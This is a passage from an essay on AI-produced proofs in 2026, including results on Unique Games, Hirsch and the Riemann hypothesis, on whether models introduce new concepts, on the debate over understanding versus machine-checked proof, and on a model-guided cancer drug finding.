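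By November they had proofs for fluids with no outside force acting on them, including one for the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a million-dollar prize. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this proof follows one of the paths experts had expected. A computer first finds an approximate solution that blows up, and the proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. These are new and very important truths, but as far as anyone has said, they contain no new concept.

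### A code that nobody recognised

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to trace. Suppose we have to colour thousands of dots, and each rule links two of them so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, we can find it easily by choosing a colour for one dot and following the rules from there. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that if the best colouring obeys only 99% of the rules, and there are enough colours, even finding one that obeys 1% is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

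Proofs in this field often replace each colour with a long string of symbols, called a code. A checker must be able to tell when a string is wrong by reading only a few of its symbols. People supplied the conjecture, this general method and two decades of partial results, and they were still making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three researchers hurried to publish their own milestone after hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof.

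The model supplied the code, which is neither the long code nor the short code that specialists know. In messages that Aaronson published, Dana Moshkovitz called it "completely new" and "bizarre", the result of a "crazy recursive construction". But she thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code.

The theorem is on the fourth level, and the code is one of the better candidates for the fifth. Moshkovitz knows the field well enough to recognise a borrowed idea, but she wrote this on the night of the release, and she found the paper nearly impossible to read without AI. The code has already helped to answer a question that people could not answer, which the fifth level requires. If researchers find other uses for it, it will be hard to deny that a model has introduced a concept.

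On 24 November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimisation. We can get from any corner of a cube to any other along at most three edges. Warren Hirsch conjectured in 1957 that the number of edges needed is never more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010 with a shape in 43 dimensions, but his example only slightly exceeded the limit. The polynomial conjecture proposes a looser limit, a fixed power of the number of faces and dimensions, and OpenAI's result rules that out too. People posed the question and knew from Santos that the original limit could fail, but the model produced the much stronger disproof, which Lean has checked,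 so the result belongs on the fourth level.

A day earlier, two companies had proved the same theorem. It concerns the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For large tables there are fast ways to calculate the determinant, and Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that there are none for the permanent that use only addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic released a proof and OpenAI followed later that day with another. For a table with n rows, the two proofs show that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

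- Anthropic: exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))
- OpenAI: exp(c · (log n)^(5/4))

for some constant c > 0. Both grow faster than any fixed power of n, and Anthropic's bound is the stronger. The different bounds suggest that neither company simply copied the other, so success here may have depended less on a particular person's guidance than it did for the Riemann hypothesis.

### Alpöge, Claude and the primes

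*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof, by contrast, took an expert, Alpöge, months of work. He had planned since his student days to attack the problem. He had a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he steered Claude towards the corresponding setting for the primes. He says that Claude far outpaced him from there, and admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

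Much of the material in the proof came from people. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a web of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with the study of symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But existing knowledge now includes things that AI found, and one of these gave Alpöge a starting point. He recognised an old method, due to the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, in an argument that OpenAI had published among its own results.

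The released proof had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, recompiled all of it, confirmed that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms, ran it through a second, independently written checker, and found no errors. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

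### Counting a zero more than once

The central idea grew out of Stepanov's method, which shows fairly well what the model added. Stepanov was studying equations such as

y² = x³ + x + 1

in arithmetic modulo a prime p, where we keep only the remainder after division by p. For p = 5 the equation has eight solutions. One is x = 2, y = 1, since 8 + 2 + 1 = 11 leaves a remainder of 1. The counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for such an equation limits how far the number of solutions can be from p, namely to about √p. The original hypothesis likewise says that the number of primes up to X strays from its expected value by hardly more than √X.

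Stepanov's proof from 1969 limits the number of values of x that give a solution. In outline it goes like this:

1. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, even if we count repeated zeros more than once. For example, (x − 3)²(x − 7) has degree 3 and is zero twice at 3 and once at 7.
2. Construct a polynomial that is zero M times at every x that gives a solution. There can be at most D/M such values. If the degree is 1,000 and every zero counts ten times, there are at most 100.
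3. To check that a zero counts M times, check that the polynomial and its first M − 1 derivatives are all zero there. This is cheap modulo p. The derivative of xᵖ is p · xᵖ⁻¹, and p itself leaves no remainder, so the derivative vanishes. High powers of x therefore behave like constants, and the degree can stay low.
4. Choose M. The limit in step 2 works out at roughly p/2 + a · M + b · p/M, where a and b don't depend on p.

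The first term is what we would expect, because about half of all values of x give a solution, usually with two values of y each. The other two terms are the possible error. If a and b are 1 and p is near 10,000, they add up as follows:

| M | M + p/M |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 |

The best choice of M is about √p, which makes the error about √p as well. The same argument, applied to the values of x that give no solution, shows that there can't be too few solutions either.

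For the ordinary primes, this method gets stuck at step 3. A whole number has no useful derivative, so it is unclear what it would mean for something to vanish ten times. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that the new proof imitates repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry, and each lift in the chain substitutes for one more repetition of the zero. Alpöge writes that the simplified version led him and Claude to such chains together. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge thinks this length would astonish other mathematicians, though he adds that it could hardly have been anything else.

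Stepanov's method shows why. His M was about √p, so √X is the natural counterpart. The suggestion draws an analogy between two fields that people had built, but it may be more than a new combination, because mathematicians have long wanted something that plays the part of a derivative for whole numbers. If others can use this substitute outside the proof, it will have a good claim to be a new concept, which is more than Marcus had heard of when he wrote about the proof. For now, the credit to Claude rests mainly on the word of Alpöge, who works for the company that makes it.

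### Knowing that without knowing why

On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems but say that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Eight days earlier, Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had given the example of the Navier–Stokes equations. Weather forecasters don't need to know whether the equations blow up, because their programs already work well enough. Mathematicians valued the problem for what they would learn while solving it. Tao (2026) feared that a mainly AI-generated answer could spoil it as a source of further advances.

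*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) adds a distinction between two notions of proof. A logical proof consists of steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof lets people grasp why the theorem is true and use its ideas elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede think this gives us an answer but no solution, like the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that gives 42 as the answer to life, the universe and everything.

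The comparison is unfair in one respect, since mathematicians know exactly what the Riemann hypothesis says, while nobody in the novel knows the question to which 42 is the answer. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. The results that needed only the version now proved became theorems at once, although nobody could explain the whole proof. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, points out that people already accept programs that nobody understands. A neural network can beat a grandmaster at chess even though no one can say what insight about chess it uses.

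Understanding may also come later, as it often has with human proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls that as a student he checked every step of an early manuscript by Johan Håstad, but had no intuition for the proof when his adviser asked. He understood the result only years later, when he co-wrote a different proof. Sernau's version of the Riemann proof shows how fast a proof can shrink, but a short proof isn't necessarily clear. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, still a draft, was already 265 pages long two days after the release and relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

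So the medallists may be right about what mathematics is for, and about the harm companies do by treating its problems as trophies. *Will AI kill off the mathematician?* (Ball, 2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, was more hopeful at a Royal Society meeting in October, where he said he expected "a golden age of mathematical discovery".

### Definitions and Babylonians

In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, a former research mathematician, makes an objection that bears more directly on novelty. He says that his second-best theorem was shockingly easy to prove. He took a dozen or so classical papers in a small field, replaced their axioms with slightly more general ones, and needed only a few more pages. The hard part was sensing that a theorem like this should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to state. One of these definitions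 later became the "magic ingredient" in his proof of a classical conjecture. That proof made his name, but he thinks the definitions were the better work and complains that mathematicians give no credit for definitions.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, attacks sceptics who respond to every advance by saying that nobody ever doubted it and that the next one will be the real test. This doesn't apply to Bessis, who wrote in April, before the big proofs of the autumn. But his example doesn't show that models can't find new concepts. He found his by loosening known axioms, and a program could try thousands of variations on them. Nearly all would be worthless, as with Gwern's pairs, and no proof checker can pick out the good ones. A partial test is whether a definition makes old proofs shorter or new ones possible, as his did.

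In *All the math we will not see*, Della Corte (2026) imagines that Babylon had today's AI technology in 600 BC, with only Egyptian and Babylonian mathematics to train on. He doubts that anyone would expect this AI to produce Archimedes' results on floating bodies by itself, or a similar AI in the London of 1550 to invent the abstract algebra of the twentieth century. He thinks people are more confident about today's AI only because they don't know what future mathematics will look like. Mathematics grows out of earlier mathematics, mental work that we barely understand, and stimuli from the world, such as the study of heat, which led to Fourier analysis. A model has far more earlier mathematics to draw on than any person, but almost no stimuli from the world.

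This is an untested intuition, and the comparison favours people. No single Babylonian would have reached Archimedes' mathematics either. That took generations of people who kept building, trading, measuring and finding new problems. A fairer test would let the Babylonian AI run for centuries, store its results and receive new observations. Della Corte also grants that AI might one day propose new paradigms of its own. His main worry is that if everyone relies on the same tools, mathematics will become more uniform and we will never see what people would have created.

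Kasirzadeh (2026), a philosopher at DeepMind, helps clarify this disagreement by contrasting two models of progress in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*. On the "checklist model", progress mostly means solving a list of major problems that people drew up fairly recently, which makes 2026 an extraordinary year. On the "generative encounter model", progress is open-ended and depends on human purposes and experience, so mathematics isn't nearly finished, and the worth of the new proofs will depend on what people do with them. The second model is a reply to those who think that AI has ended mathematics. It also answers those who dismiss the proofs because nobody understands them yet, since on this view there is always more to do after a problem is solved.

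### A drug and a little interferon

In an experimental science, laboratory tests can supply the contact with the world that Della Corte finds missing. In October 2025 researchers from Google and Yale University reported a result from C2S-Scale, a language model with 27 billion weights that they had trained on "sentences" listing one cell's genes in order of activity. Many tumours escape the immune system because their cells display too few fragments of their proteins on the surface. The researchers wanted a drug that would increase this display only where a small amount of interferon, one of the body's immune signals, was already present.

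The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs with and without that signal. One drug it selected was silmitasertib, which doctors had already tested against cancer, though the researchers knew of no report that it had this effect. They then tested it on a type of human cell that was not in the model's training data. The drug alone did not change the display and a low dose of interferon increased it slightly, but the two together increased it by about 50%.

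People supplied the cell data, the question and the experiment, and the model picked the drug. Its prediction was a new combination, on the third level, and became a new truth when the laboratory confirmed it. This is much closer to Patel's example than any of the theorems, because it connects a known drug to a known problem, and apparently nobody had noticed the connection. But the researchers had told the model what to look for, and a result in cells in a dish does not show that the drug cures patients.
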